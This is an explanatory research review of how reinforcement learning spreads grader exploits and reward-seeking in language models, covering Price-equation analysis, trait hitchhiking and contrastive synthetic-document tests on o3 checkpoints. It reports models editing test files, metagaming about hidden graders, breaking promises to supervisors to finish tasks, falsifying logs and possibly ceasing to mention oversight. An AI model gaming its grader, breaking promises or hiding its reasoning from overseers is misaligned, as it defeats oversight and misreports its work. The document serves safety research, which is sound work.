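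With the same value of c, the behaviour equation also predicted whether RL would amplify or suppress misbehaviours under different reward functions. Reflection used these forecasts to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unwanted habits, such as heavy use of templates and unnecessary formatting. This is encouraging for developers who want to check a reward function before a full run. But unlike these habits, rare exploits are not easy to detect or common enough to measure in a few dozen groups.

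Even when the model almost never produces the exploit, researchers can estimate g by writing some examples of it, running the grader on them, and comparing their scores with those of the model's ordinary attempts. Estimating the exploit's prevalence still requires a large sample or the steering methods described earlier.

### The Price equation

The replicator equation requires a theory of how an update changes probabilities. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) instead measures the change directly and uses the Price equation. George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations.

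Give every output a trait score s, for example 1 if it uses an exploit and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The new average of the trait is the old population's average of ω × s, and ω itself averages 1. If the score of each output stays fixed, the change in the average is therefore the average of ω × s minus the average of s, which is the covariance of ω and s. If scores can change by Δs, there is a second term:

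change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Biologists call the covariance the selection term and the remainder the transmission term. For exploits, the transmission term is zero, because whether a given response edits the test file doesn't depend on which checkpoint wrote it. The transmission term matters for traits inside the model, because training can change how the model represents the same text.

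Suppose 10% of attempts use an exploit, and an update multiplies the probability of each of these attempts by 1.18 and of every other attempt by 0.98. The covariance between exploit use and the multiplier is 0.1 × 1.18 − 0.1 = 0.018, so the exploit rate rises by 1.8 percentage points to 11.8%. The log-odds of an exploit rise by ln(1.18/0.98), or about 0.19, and will rise by the same amount at every step if the ratio between the multipliers stays the same. A log-odds gain of 0.05 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.05.

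The Price equation also shows what Reflection's 318 runs tested. Suppose each update multiplies an attempt's probability by 1 + cA, where A is the attempt's advantage. The covariance of this multiplier with the reward is cσ, which is Reflection's reward equation. Its covariance with an exploit is cgπ(1 − π), so each update raises the exploit's log-odds by cg. If g is constant, this is the constant-gain version, which lacks the factor that slows rare behaviours in Reflection's behaviour equation.

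Reflection's two equations therefore conflict when the behaviour is "passing the test" and only 1% of attempts pass. In that case, the behaviour equation predicts that the pass rate grows about 50 times more slowly than the reward equation predicts. The correlation of 0.79 supports the reward equation but is little evidence of how fast a rare exploit spreads.

### Traits that spread by accompanying rewarded ones

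Soubki and colleagues use "trait hitchhiking" to describe how a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target becomes more or less common as updates shift probability towards or away from outputs that have it. They compare this to how Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, bred silver foxes only for tameness and within a few generations also got foxes with floppy ears and spotted coats.

They first simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality determined how likely each action was to earn reward. They also assigned the actions a trait that correlated with this quality but had no effect on reward. Training with GRPO made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

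They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right in 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of cases depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure how much the model followed suggestions, they gave it 512 questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether its answer changed when the suggestion did.

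Some runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. This happened in one of three runs when training suggestions were right 50% of the time, and in two of three at both 75% and 90%. It did not happen in any run at 10% or 25%, or without suggestions. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so the habit appeared only when following suggestions was more accurate than guessing. Without suggestions, the model learned the arithmetic and answered 99% of the test questions correctly.

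A sound grader therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning a shortcut if the prompts let that shortcut earn reward. But following suggestions differs from a fox's floppy ears because it was itself a way to earn reward. The researchers' definition covers both habits that cause high scores and habits that merely accompany them, and developers would deal with the two kinds differently.

Wong and colleagues' filtered runs, which kept correct solutions that also replaced the tests, come closer to pure hitchhiking. Replacing the tests added nothing to the score of those solutions. But every attempt that replaced the tests and remained after filtering was correct, while many honest attempts failed. Replacing the tests therefore had a positive selective advantage, which is enough to explain how it could spread despite the filter.

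The Price estimates closely matched the measured changes in Soubki and colleagues' experiments, with the average estimate at the end of the arithmetic runs falling within 0.016 of the measured value. This agreement confirms that the sampling worked, but it doesn't show what caused the change. When an output's trait score stays the same, the equation is true by definition, so it would hold equally well for SFT or for training with random rewards. The selection term measures how probability moved between outputs, whether or not reward caused the movement. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have already occurred, and say that forecasting requires further assumptions.

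Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines which training pressures produce the change. Apollo, an AI safety research organisation, worked with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. On 3 December 2026 they introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying these pressures, and reported empirical tests across RL pipelines and models. They want measurements that can settle the still mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread, and that can help direct interventions at the cause. For example, if the habit of replacing tests spreads because it occurs alongside correct solutions, the remedy is to penalise the habit itself.

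### Dividing a rise between the checkpoint and the reward

Under a constant gain, the final log-odds are the starting log-odds, which come from the checkpoint, plus the sum of the gains during the RL run. If two checkpoints use an exploit in 0.1% and 1% of attempts, and each is trained for 120 steps at a gain of 0.05 per step, both gain 6 in log-odds and end at 29% and 80%. The gap between them grows from 0.9 percentage points to 51 but stays at 2.3 in log-odds, so the difference in starting checkpoints explains the whole gap, even though most of the percentage-point gap appeared during RL.

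Researchers can examine the reward's contribution by scoring the same attempts with different graders. In the group of eight, replacing the exploitable grader with the sound one changed g from +1.48 to −0.66. This calculation requires no new training and predicts whether the exploit should initially become more or less common under each grader. It is a useful check before a paired RL run but can't replace one, because the models begin to produce different attempts after the first updates.

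The two contributions are not fully separate, because g depends on the checkpoint as well as the grader. If an attempt that edits the tests passes and the other seven fail, g is 3.02. If six of the other seven pass honestly, g is 0.43. The same exploit therefore gains less from the same grader when the checkpoint is better at the task. In Reflection's behaviour equation, the starting rate also affects the speed of growth, so the two contributions multiply instead of adding.

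Chance also causes change. Three arithmetic runs in which suggestions were right half the time used the same starting model and reward function, but the model learned to follow suggestions in only one of them. Neither the checkpoint nor the reward explains that difference, and only repeated runs can show how large it is. Biologists call this kind of random change drift, and it has the largest effect when a variant is rare.

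### Where the calculation fails

**Exploits that never appear.** If π is zero, the predicted change is zero however well the exploit would score. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function evaluates. Reflection had this problem when teaching Beam to decline questions it couldn't answer. The model rarely declined at first, so the team added examples of declining to SFT to give RL something to reinforce. The prediction also misses exploits that the model discovers late in a run, because measurements at step 0 can't include them.

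A behaviour's advantage can vary between questions. Reflection gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Declining therefore scores 0.2 more than answering, on average, if the model would be right 30% of the time, and 0.3 less if it would be right 80% of the time. Because reward can favour declining on some questions and answering on others, an average of g over all the questions could be near zero. The advantage also changes as the model learns. An exploit's advantage may fall because honest attempts improve, or because a better exploit spreads and raises the scores it is compared with.

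Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 steps of RL on maths problems. A feature's correlation with reward at step 0 generally predicted the direction it moved. But most of the movement was over by steps 3 to 5, although the model's answers kept improving after that. Features with similar starting correlations also followed different paths.

**Skills that improve.** The equation assumes that the model already knows how to perform a behaviour. *Select and Improve* (2026) distinguishes selecting among strategies seen in pretraining from getting better at one of them. It finds that selection can matter more, but ability can still limit how fast a behaviour spreads. In Wang and colleagues' runs with a planted bias, the fixed structure, which was hard for the model to produce, gained only about 0.004 log-odds per step as it spread, compared with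 about 0.10 for the rewarded words, although both earned the same bonus.

**Generalisation between tasks.** Reflection trained Beam on tasks in which it had to ask a simulated user for missing information. Afterwards, Beam asked unnecessary questions in other conversations, and the team had to add penalties there. Calculating selection by reward in those conversations alone would have missed the cause, because the habit came from reward on other tasks.

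Such effects are hard to forecast. megasilverfist's LessWrong post *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (2026) describes a contest to predict how fine-tuning a model on one of 24 tendencies would change the others. The best entry's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the results, and the highest achievable score was about 0.85. The experiment used SFT, so RL may behave differently, but a model of selection within one task doesn't include the information needed to predict effects on other tendencies.

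### Why the growth rate doesn't reveal a motive

The equations count attempts by what the model did. If 10% of attempts edit the test file, the calculation gives the same g and predicts the same growth whether all of those edits come from habit or half come from reasoning about the grader.

Training can also change the mixture. In Reflection's update, the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours gets the larger increase in log-weight, so a small early lead can grow. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls this "rich-get-richer". The results of Moya and colleagues' digit task are consistent with this pattern, although copying hints may also have spread more easily because it was simpler. If the starting ratio of copied hints to correct solutions had lasted, about 44% of responses would have been correct after training, instead of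 2.2%. If motives compete in the same way, whichever of a habit and a score drive starts slightly ahead could displace the other, and the exploit rate would look the same in both cases.

A score drive could still have an advantage that doesn't show up within any one task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reasoning about reward with behaviours that score well without it. In the model, reasoning about reward can start out rarer and still dominate if the RL environments are diverse enough. If its initial rarity and the diversity of the environments are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

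Reflection's update roughly quantifies Mallen and Shlegeris's argument that a general tendency can gain from every environment. If the general tendency is a tenth as common as each local habit and scores equally well, it needs about ten environments to grow as fast. This assumes that learning in one environment carries over fully to the rest, and a comment on *Physics of RL* says the argument depends on this transfer. The comment adds that reasoning about reward may help a model find better strategies, so such reasoning could become more common even if it scored poorly at first.

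To apply this argument to a real run, researchers would need to know how often the model reasoned about its grader at the start and how far that reasoning transferred between environments. They can't get either figure from the exploit rate and the selective advantage of the exploit. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, similarly distinguishes changing a model's actions from changing its motivations, and warns that it is still hard to predict how interventions will affect motivations. A penalty that gives test editing a negative g should make the edits rarer, but a model with a score drive could look for an exploit that the penalty doesn't cover.

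## Testing whether a checkpoint follows what it believes the grader rewards

Changing what a checkpoint believes about its grader, and seeing whether its behaviour follows, is a more direct test of whether it is driven to score well than measuring how often it exploits the grader. Exploit rates alone can't show this drive, because habit can produce the same rate, and a checkpoint that has the drive may find nothing to exploit in a sound grader.

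Contrastive SDF, which Apollo Research and OpenAI published in July 2026, tests this by teaching two copies of the checkpoint opposite claims about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues applied it to checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Their results hold only for the kind of task they tested, mainly coding.

### What the o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the written reasoning of checkpoints from the same run, the part of o3's RL that aimed to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's story, such as hidden tests or how a response will be scored. It became more common over the run, both in alignment evaluations and in difficult engineering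 tasks. In the alignment evaluations, the share of attempts in which the written reasoning mentioned that the task might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run didn't train on such tasks.

In Log Falsification, a scenario that pressures the model to falsify readings above a permitted limit, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth. Tracking only exploits would have missed this change, because the observed rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments remained very low over the same part of the run.

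Written reasoning is still a poor measure of how strongly a model is driven to score well. A model can think about its grader and then ignore it. In one scenario, the o3 checkpoints considered an increasingly wide range of ideas about what was rewarded, but the last checkpoint took misaligned actions about as often as the first. The reasoning is also hard to interpret. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, which the researchers noticed only through extensive manual review. A reply, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, disputes their reading of the transcripts.

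Models may also stop writing down their thoughts about oversight. Between the late checkpoint and the released version of o3, metagaming in Log Falsification fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had learned not to mention oversight.

Different written signs of reward-seeking can lead to different conclusions. Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late checkpoint on tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking. Both reasoned about satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but the late checkpoint searched for grading scripts more often. The researchers therefore wanted a test that depends on what the model does, without requiring it to explain why.

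### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

The test needs a choice that has no bearing on whether the code works. Højmark and colleagues used three choices of Python style:

- **Building a list:** a list comprehension, which does the job in a single expression, or an explicit for-loop.
- **Quotation marks:** single or double.
- **Handling errors:** catching an error and continuing with a fallback, or stopping at once.

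In the duration task, the function could pass the tests by collecting the hours and minutes with either a comprehension or a loop. If a model's choice changes with its beliefs about who prefers which style, the change shows whose preferences it is following.

The researchers call each party whose preferences might guide the model an authority. They used four:

- **The grader** is an automated OpenAI system that scores code during RLVR.
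- **Users** are the worldwide community of developers who work with AI coding assistants.
- **OpenAI's leadership** represents the developer of the model.
- **EU law** is a control, based on invented regulations such as a "Digital Code Clarity Act". The researchers expected it to matter least to a model writing code.

Each of the 24 imaginary worlds combines one of four authorities, one of three style choices and one of two possible preferences for that choice. For each world, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens. One document is the script of a code-review video where an engineer explains that solutions with list comprehensions pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. Another is the transcript of a company meeting about OpenAI's supposed insistence on double quotation marks.

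To compare the grader with users, for example, the researchers train one copy on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents about the grader and those about users are equal in number and almost exactly equal in total tokens. Both copies then attempt the same programming tasks, whose prompts mention none of these preferences.

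In early experiments, fine-tuned models answered questions about the documents correctly but often failed to use the information when they wrote code. The researchers therefore removed two parts of Slocum and colleagues' method, a marker at the start of every document and ordinary text mixed in with the synthetic documents. Both had kept models from bringing up the new facts where they were irrelevant. Removing them makes the beliefs more likely to affect the code, but also slightly easier for a model to recognise as implanted.

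### Calculating the gap

Let R be the share of valid answers that use comprehensions. The gap between the copies is:

gap = log-odds of R(grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops) − log-odds of R(grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader over users, and a negative gap means the reverse. The researchers repeat the calculation for quotation marks and error handling, then average the three gaps.

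Suppose each copy gives 300 valid answers. The copy that believes the grader rewards comprehensions uses them in 240, and the other copy uses them in 120. After adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each copy's results, the rates are 241/302 and 121/302, or 79.8% and 40.1%. Their log-odds are 1.37 and −0.40, so the gap is 1.78.

Log-odds also help when a model already strongly favours one style. If the copies use comprehensions in 297 and 285 of their 300 answers, the rates differ by only 4 percentage points, but the log-odds gap is 1.43. But this second gap depends on just 12 answers, so it is much less certain.

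Suppose that a model's usual log-odds of writing a comprehension are b, that a belief about the grader moves them by g in the direction the grader rewards, and that a belief about users moves them by u. The log-odds are then b + g − u in one copy and b − g + u in the other, so the gap is 2(g − u). The model's usual tendency to write comprehensions, b, cancels out. So does any effect of the documents simply mentioning comprehensions, provided it is equally strong in both copies.

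The gap therefore measures only the difference between how strongly a model follows its grader and how strongly it follows its users. A model that follows both equally has a gap of zero, even if it follows both strongly.

### Why one authority is not enough

Højmark and colleagues first tried a simpler test, in which the documents described only one authority's preference at a time. They applied it to models they had trained to please a known authority. The shift in coding style was about the same whichever authority the documents described, so the test could not identify which authority a model was trying to please.

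The models' reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that an EU regulation favoured list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote list comprehensions to please them. The researchers call this belief transfer, because a belief about what one authority prefers has changed the model's belief about what another prefers.

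Suppose that the documents describe only the grader's preference and the language model infers that users share it. This inference can be reasonable, since graders are supposed to reward what users want. In the simple model above, the difference between the copies is then 2(g + u), so a language model with no interest in its grader (g = 0) still shows a large difference if it cares about users.

The contrastive version blocks the inference by stating that users want the opposite, but it doesn't cover authorities that the documents leave out. For example, a model might assume that its written guidelines agree with the grader and write comprehensions to follow those guidelines. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that an authority they didn't test could influence the model more than the grader does. Comparing the grader with several other authorities in turn reduces this problem but can't eliminate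 it.

### Testing models with a known preference

Nobody knows in advance which authority an ordinary checkpoint follows, so researchers can't directly check whether the test gives the right answer. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

To create the training data, they gave the original model tasks in which the three authorities wanted incompatible things and told it which one to serve. They kept the attempts in which it did so, then had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that authority were its own goal. They trained each version on about 34 million tokens of these attempts.

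Before applying contrastive SDF, the researchers checked whether the training had worked. When asked whose preferences they optimised for, the grader-pleasing model named the grader in 99% of answers, the leadership-pleasing model named the leadership in 94%, and the user-pleasing model named users in 82%. In new tasks of the kind used for training, the models acted for the intended authority in 67% to 72% of 54 attempts.

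They then ran contrastive SDF and measured coding style in four sets of tasks. On short Python problems, every gap was in the direction of the authority that the model had learned to please. For example, in the comparison with users, the copies of the grader-pleasing model differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used comprehensions. Across all four sets, 33 of the 36 average gaps had the expected sign.

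The three exceptions all came from the user-pleasing model. Its log-odds gap was 1.07 in favour of users on short Python problems, but slightly in favour of the grader in the other three sets. Taken at face value, those three results would suggest that a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards its grader.

The researchers attribute this result to the model rather than the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already tended to favour the grader, so the training had to overcome that tendency. Earlier versions of the user-pleasing model also fell back on OpenAI's rules about whose instructions take priority, and the gaps in the grader's favour shrank with more varied data and longer training. The researchers also say this model had learned its role least well. Its answers to direct questions support that, but its actions in the new tasks do not. It acted for users in 72% of them, the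 highest of the three rates, although the differences are small enough to be chance.

Training moved the gap towards users in all four sets of tasks, compared with the original model. The test was therefore better at detecting a change in preference than at showing which authority the model preferred. This matters for comparing checkpoints because some biases should affect every checkpoint alike. If the documents about the grader were more convincing than those about users, the gap would be too large at every checkpoint, but that bias alone would not make the gap grow from one checkpoint to the next.

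The validation has other limits. All three models learned from examples that contained explicit reasoning about pleasing someone, whereas a score drive that develops through RL may be less explicit. Contrastive SDF also weakened the preferences it was supposed to measure. Afterward, the models acted for the intended authority in only 37% to 46% of attempts, but still about three times as often as for either alternative. The researchers also found larger grader gaps in models trained to exploit their graders. Others have since tested Olmo 3 for a score drive.

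### Four checkpoints from one o3 run

Højmark and colleagues tested four evenly spaced checkpoints from the o3 run, all from before safety training. The four authorities form six pairs, each with three choices of style and two opposite sets of beliefs, so each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, or 144 across all four.

Each copy attempted 14 sets of coding tasks, usually about 300 times per set. Four were the sets used in the validation:

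- **Short Python Tasks** contains 100 problems that the model answers in a single turn.
- **Agentic Coding** contains 133 programming exercises that the model solves with tools.
- **Ethical-Dilemma Coding** combines a programming task with a moral choice.
- **Broken Promises Coding** requires a tool that the model must promise not to use.

The other ten tasks also put the model in a difficult position while it writes code. In one, it files a safety report for an airline whose sensor readings all exceed the legal limit. In another, it can sabotage a script that is about to shut down its machine. The researchers added these tasks because they expected ambiguous situations to make the model think more about grading. For this experiment they recorded only the style of the code, not whether the model behaved honestly.

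The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Given the number of answers they collected, Højmark and colleagues calculated a probability of 1.000, rounded to three decimal places, that each gap had grown.

The gaps between other authorities, which served as controls, changed comparatively little. The probability of an increase was 0.623 for users against leadership, 0.835 for leadership against EU law and 0.980 for users against EU law. The last gap almost certainly grew, but by much less than the grader gaps.

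The rise also varied between tasks. The table gives the probability that each grader gap was larger at the late checkpoint, for the four original sets of tasks and the two added sets with the weakest evidence.

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python Tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Broken Promises Coding | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
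| Ethical-Dilemma Coding | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic Coding | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Shutdown script | 0.874 | 0.670 | 0.871 |
| Choosing a successor's specification | 0.837 | 0.710 | 0.693 |

On Ethical-Dilemma Coding, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. Agentic Coding, the set closest to ordinary programming work with tools, gives no clear evidence of a rise in any comparison. Across the ten added sets, 20 of the 30 probabilities exceeded 0.95. The researchers don't know why some tasks showed less growth. Those tasks may bring out less reward-seeking, or the model may recall the documents less often during them.

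The probabilities overstate how certain the result is, because they account for chance variation between answers but not between fine-tuning runs. Each combination of checkpoint, authorities and beliefs had only one fine-tuned copy per style. All 14 sets of tasks used the same copies, so an unusual copy could affect every set. Agreement between the sets is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between 14 separate experiments.

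To see how much fine-tuning runs vary, Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times on the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The final rates of comprehensions ranged from 82% to 86%, a spread of about 0.3 in log-odds. Because this spread is small, chance in fine-tuning seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although it could explain the smaller changes. This evidence is limited, since any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents and the experiment used an earlier version of the method. All the checkpoints also come from a single RL run, so the results can't show how often such a rise would occur in other runs.

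### Keeping a promise or finishing the task

Choosing quotation marks to suit the grader does little harm, so Højmark and colleagues also tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader affect its honesty. They wrote documents about situations in which a rule prevents an AI agent from finishing its task. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

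They tested the early and late checkpoints on Broken Promises Coding. The model can finish this task only with a file-editing tool that requires special permission. To get permission, it must promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool, so it then has to either break its promise or fail the task.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
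|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.7 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance variation between attempts can't explain such a large increase. In a second scenario, Log Falsification, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

The checkpoints' behaviour before fine-tuning complicates the result. The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it noticeably less honest, but learning that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, including the set in which the grader rewards breaking promises.

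Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, since all of them discuss it. This effect cancels out of the difference if it is equally strong in both copies, but it limits what the separate figures of 87% and 9% show. They show only that, after training on documents about honesty, the late checkpoint's promise-keeping depended heavily on which party it believed wanted honesty. They don't estimate how the original checkpoint would behave if its grader changed.

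This experiment is also less well controlled than the one on coding style. It compares the grader only with OpenAI's leadership and lacks the coding-style experiment's comparisons between users, leadership and EU law. The documents also describe situations that resemble the test. The late checkpoint could have been better at recognising this resemblance and applying what it had read, which would widen the gap even if its tendency to follow the grader had not grown.

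### Could the later checkpoints simply make better use of the documents?

The same question arises for coding style. Højmark and colleagues argue that if later checkpoints followed whatever authority the documents described, every gap would have risen, including those between users, leadership and EU law. But those gaps started near zero, so they would not necessarily have risen.

Suppose at the early checkpoint a belief about the grader moves the log-odds by 0.6, while beliefs about users and leadership each move them by 0.1. The gap between the grader and users is 2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.0, and the gap between users and leadership is 0. If a later checkpoint applies everything it learned from the documents twice as strongly, the first gap doubles to 2.0 and the second stays at 0. The same pattern would appear if the model had become more responsive only to beliefs about its grader. The controls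 show that the rise involves the grader, but the researchers need other evidence to rule out a general improvement in using the documents.

#### Recall of the documents

When asked directly which authority preferred which style, every checkpoint identified the grader's preference with almost perfect accuracy. Accuracy on the other authorities' preferences was also high and showed no consistent change over the run, so later checkpoints had not learned the facts noticeably better than earlier ones.

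They did mention the facts more often while programming. Among the fifth of attempts with the longest reasoning in the ten added sets of tasks, the share that mentioned a preference from the documents rose from about 1% to 11%. The mentions also became more accurate. In one set, the share of mentions that matched the correct authority to the correct style rose from 63% to 94%.

The strictest check kept only attempts in which the model's reasoning stated at least one authority's preference correctly and none incorrectly. The average grader gaps still grew, with probabilities of at least 0.997, compared with 0.598 to 0.889 for the other pairs. However, this check used very little data. In each of the ten added sets, it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts, or about three of the 300 from a typical copy, and in several it kept none. Agentic Coding also dropped out. On Short Python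 Tasks, all three probabilities fell from 1.000 to between 0.787 and 0.932.

This check is also biased towards finding a rise, because the early checkpoint had far fewer usable attempts and smoothing shrinks the gap more in small samples. If one copy uses comprehensions in all of three attempts and the other in none of three, the smoothed rates are 80% and 20%, and the gap is 2.8. If the same all-or-none split appears in 60 attempts per copy, the smoothed rates are 98.4% and 1.6%, and the gap is 8.2. The early checkpoint's gap could therefore appear smaller even if it followed the grader just as closely. The filtered results are compatible with growth in reward-seeking but add little evidence for it.

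Filtering by recall might also remove part of what the researchers want to measure, because a model that cares about its grader has more reason to think about what the grader rewards. The deliberately trained models showed a similar effect. After contrastive training that set the leadership against EU law, the leadership-pleasing model correctly stated what EU law favored in only 27% of answers. When the researchers trained it on the same EU documents without the competing ones, it answered correctly every time. It could learn the fact, but its interest in the leadership affected what it reported. The o3 checkpoints' reasoning mentioned almost no authority except the grader, which could likewise reflect a growing interest in grading, or could mean that programming tasks bring graders to mind more readily than EU law.

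#### Reasoning length and floor effects

Later checkpoints might write longer reasoning, which would give them more chances to remember the documents. To test this, Højmark and colleagues sorted attempts at the ten added sets into five groups by length and recalculated the gaps within each group. The late checkpoint's grader gaps were larger than the early one's at similar lengths, so longer reasoning doesn't account for the rise. This check is much stronger than the recall filter because the filter discards nearly all the early data.

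A floor or ceiling effect could also create a false rise in log-odds if later checkpoints almost always used one style. The researchers checked the rates before fine-tuning only on Short Python Tasks, where they were not at 0% or 100%. They also recalculated all the gaps in percentage points, and the average grader gaps still grew, each with a probability of 1.000. The same happened when they included garbled answers that the main analysis had left out. These checks convincingly address the narrow concern that the calculation itself produced the trend.

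#### Believability

During RL, a model may come to find it more plausible that a grader checks coding style and less plausible that OpenAI's leadership cares about quotation marks. The grader's gap would then grow because the model believed the other documents less. When the researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20, the late checkpoint gave ratings about 0.2 to 0.9 points lower. The drop was roughly similar for all four authorities.

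That is weak evidence against the explanation, as Højmark and colleagues recognise, because a model's rating of a document in front of it may differ from how strongly it believes the claim after training on thousands of such documents. They also searched the written reasoning from about 80,000 attempts by the models they tested for signs that a model suspected the implanted facts were false. They found one, from a model trained to exploit graders, and none from the o3 checkpoints. But the search couldn't detect doubts that a model didn't express, and it didn't cover the ten added sets of tasks.

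In a reply to a comment on their post, Højmark and colleagues say that training on fake documents might not work for future models that are better at noticing inconsistencies. They think developers could probably train even current models to recognise false facts.

#### Graders and code as related ideas

The word "grader" may be more closely connected to programming than "user" or "EU law" is. A checkpoint that reasons more deeply about code could then recall more about graders without giving more weight to its score. Højmark and colleagues suggest, but have not run, a test that sets the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely related to code.

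The researchers point out that the rise also appears in the ten added sets, which involve dilemmas as well as programming. But the model still writes Python in all of them, and they measure its coding style. The promise-breaking experiment is better evidence against this explanation because it measures honesty, although it lacks controls for other authorities. Together, the checks make the length of reasoning and the choice of scale unlikely explanations. They do less to distinguish greater interest in the grader from a greater tendency to recall and apply documents about it.

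### Why the prompt version gives a different answer

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the opposite preferences in the prompt, which takes much less compute than fine-tuning. They gave each Python problem a short statement that the grader rewarded one style and another authority preferred the opposite, then swapped the two preferences. The models often ignored the statement, so the researchers also told them to reason about each authority's preferences.

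The prompt version worked when the researchers explicitly instructed a model to favour one authority. It also showed both o3 checkpoints leaning towards the grader, but not the expected rise over the run. The early checkpoint had the larger grader gaps when the statement appeared in the system or developer instructions. When it appeared in the user's message, the gap against users rose from 56 to 69 percentage points, but the gap against leadership barely changed, from 50 to 48. Five other prompt-based tests also gave inconsistent results on which checkpoint was more reward-seeking.

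The researchers think the late checkpoint was more likely to reason about the prompt as a possible test, which made its choices harder to interpret. Some transcripts fit this explanation, though clear cases were rare. In one, the model acknowledged that double quotation marks would score better, wondered whether the conversation was testing its loyalty to OpenAI, and used single quotation marks. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which could have reduced its gaps regardless of its interest in the grader.

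One reason they give for trusting contrastive SDF over the prompt version is that it recovers the order they expected, with more reward-seeking after more RL. That argument is partly circular, because they set out to test whether RL increases reward-seeking. A stronger reason is that contrastive SDF tests the fine-tuned copies on ordinary tasks, with no stated conflict that could reveal the test's purpose. Even so, because the two versions disagree, the evidence that reward-seeking rises comes mainly from one method. A more independent check would be to apply both versions to checkpoints in which researchers had deliberately strengthened a score drive by known amounts, and see which version ordered them correctly.

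## Telling a score drive from accumulated exploits

A score drive and a high exploit rate can each occur without the other. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that sees it could hardcode the answers to unit tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and solves the task honestly. That model has a score drive but an exploit rate of zero. The boat-racing agent circled for points without any concept of a score, so it had a high exploit rate but no score drive. Researchers therefore need comparisons in which a score drive and accumulated exploits would lead to different results.

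### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that RL has taught a model to edit the test file in tasks like the duration task.

| Comparison | Score drive | Exploit patterns only | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loophole from training | Exploits it | Exploits it | No, so the comparison is useless |
| An unseen loophole that needs a similar action | Exploits it if it finds it | Exploits it if the habit is broad enough | Barely |
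| An unseen loophole that needs a very different action | Exploits it if it finds it | Rarely exploits it | Yes |
| New belief that the grader rewards a harmless coding style | Adopts the style | Keeps its usual style | Yes |
| New belief that the grader restores the original tests | Stops editing them | Keeps editing them | Yes |
| Exploit rate after RL with a sound grader | Low | Low | No, so the comparison is useless |
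| Sensitivity to beliefs about the grader after RL with a sound grader | May grow | Doesn't grow | Only if it grows |
| Exploit rate during more RL with the loophole closed | Falls | Falls | No, so the comparison is useless |
| Exploit rate once the model learns that the loophole is open again | Rises immediately | Stays low until exploits earn reward again | Yes |

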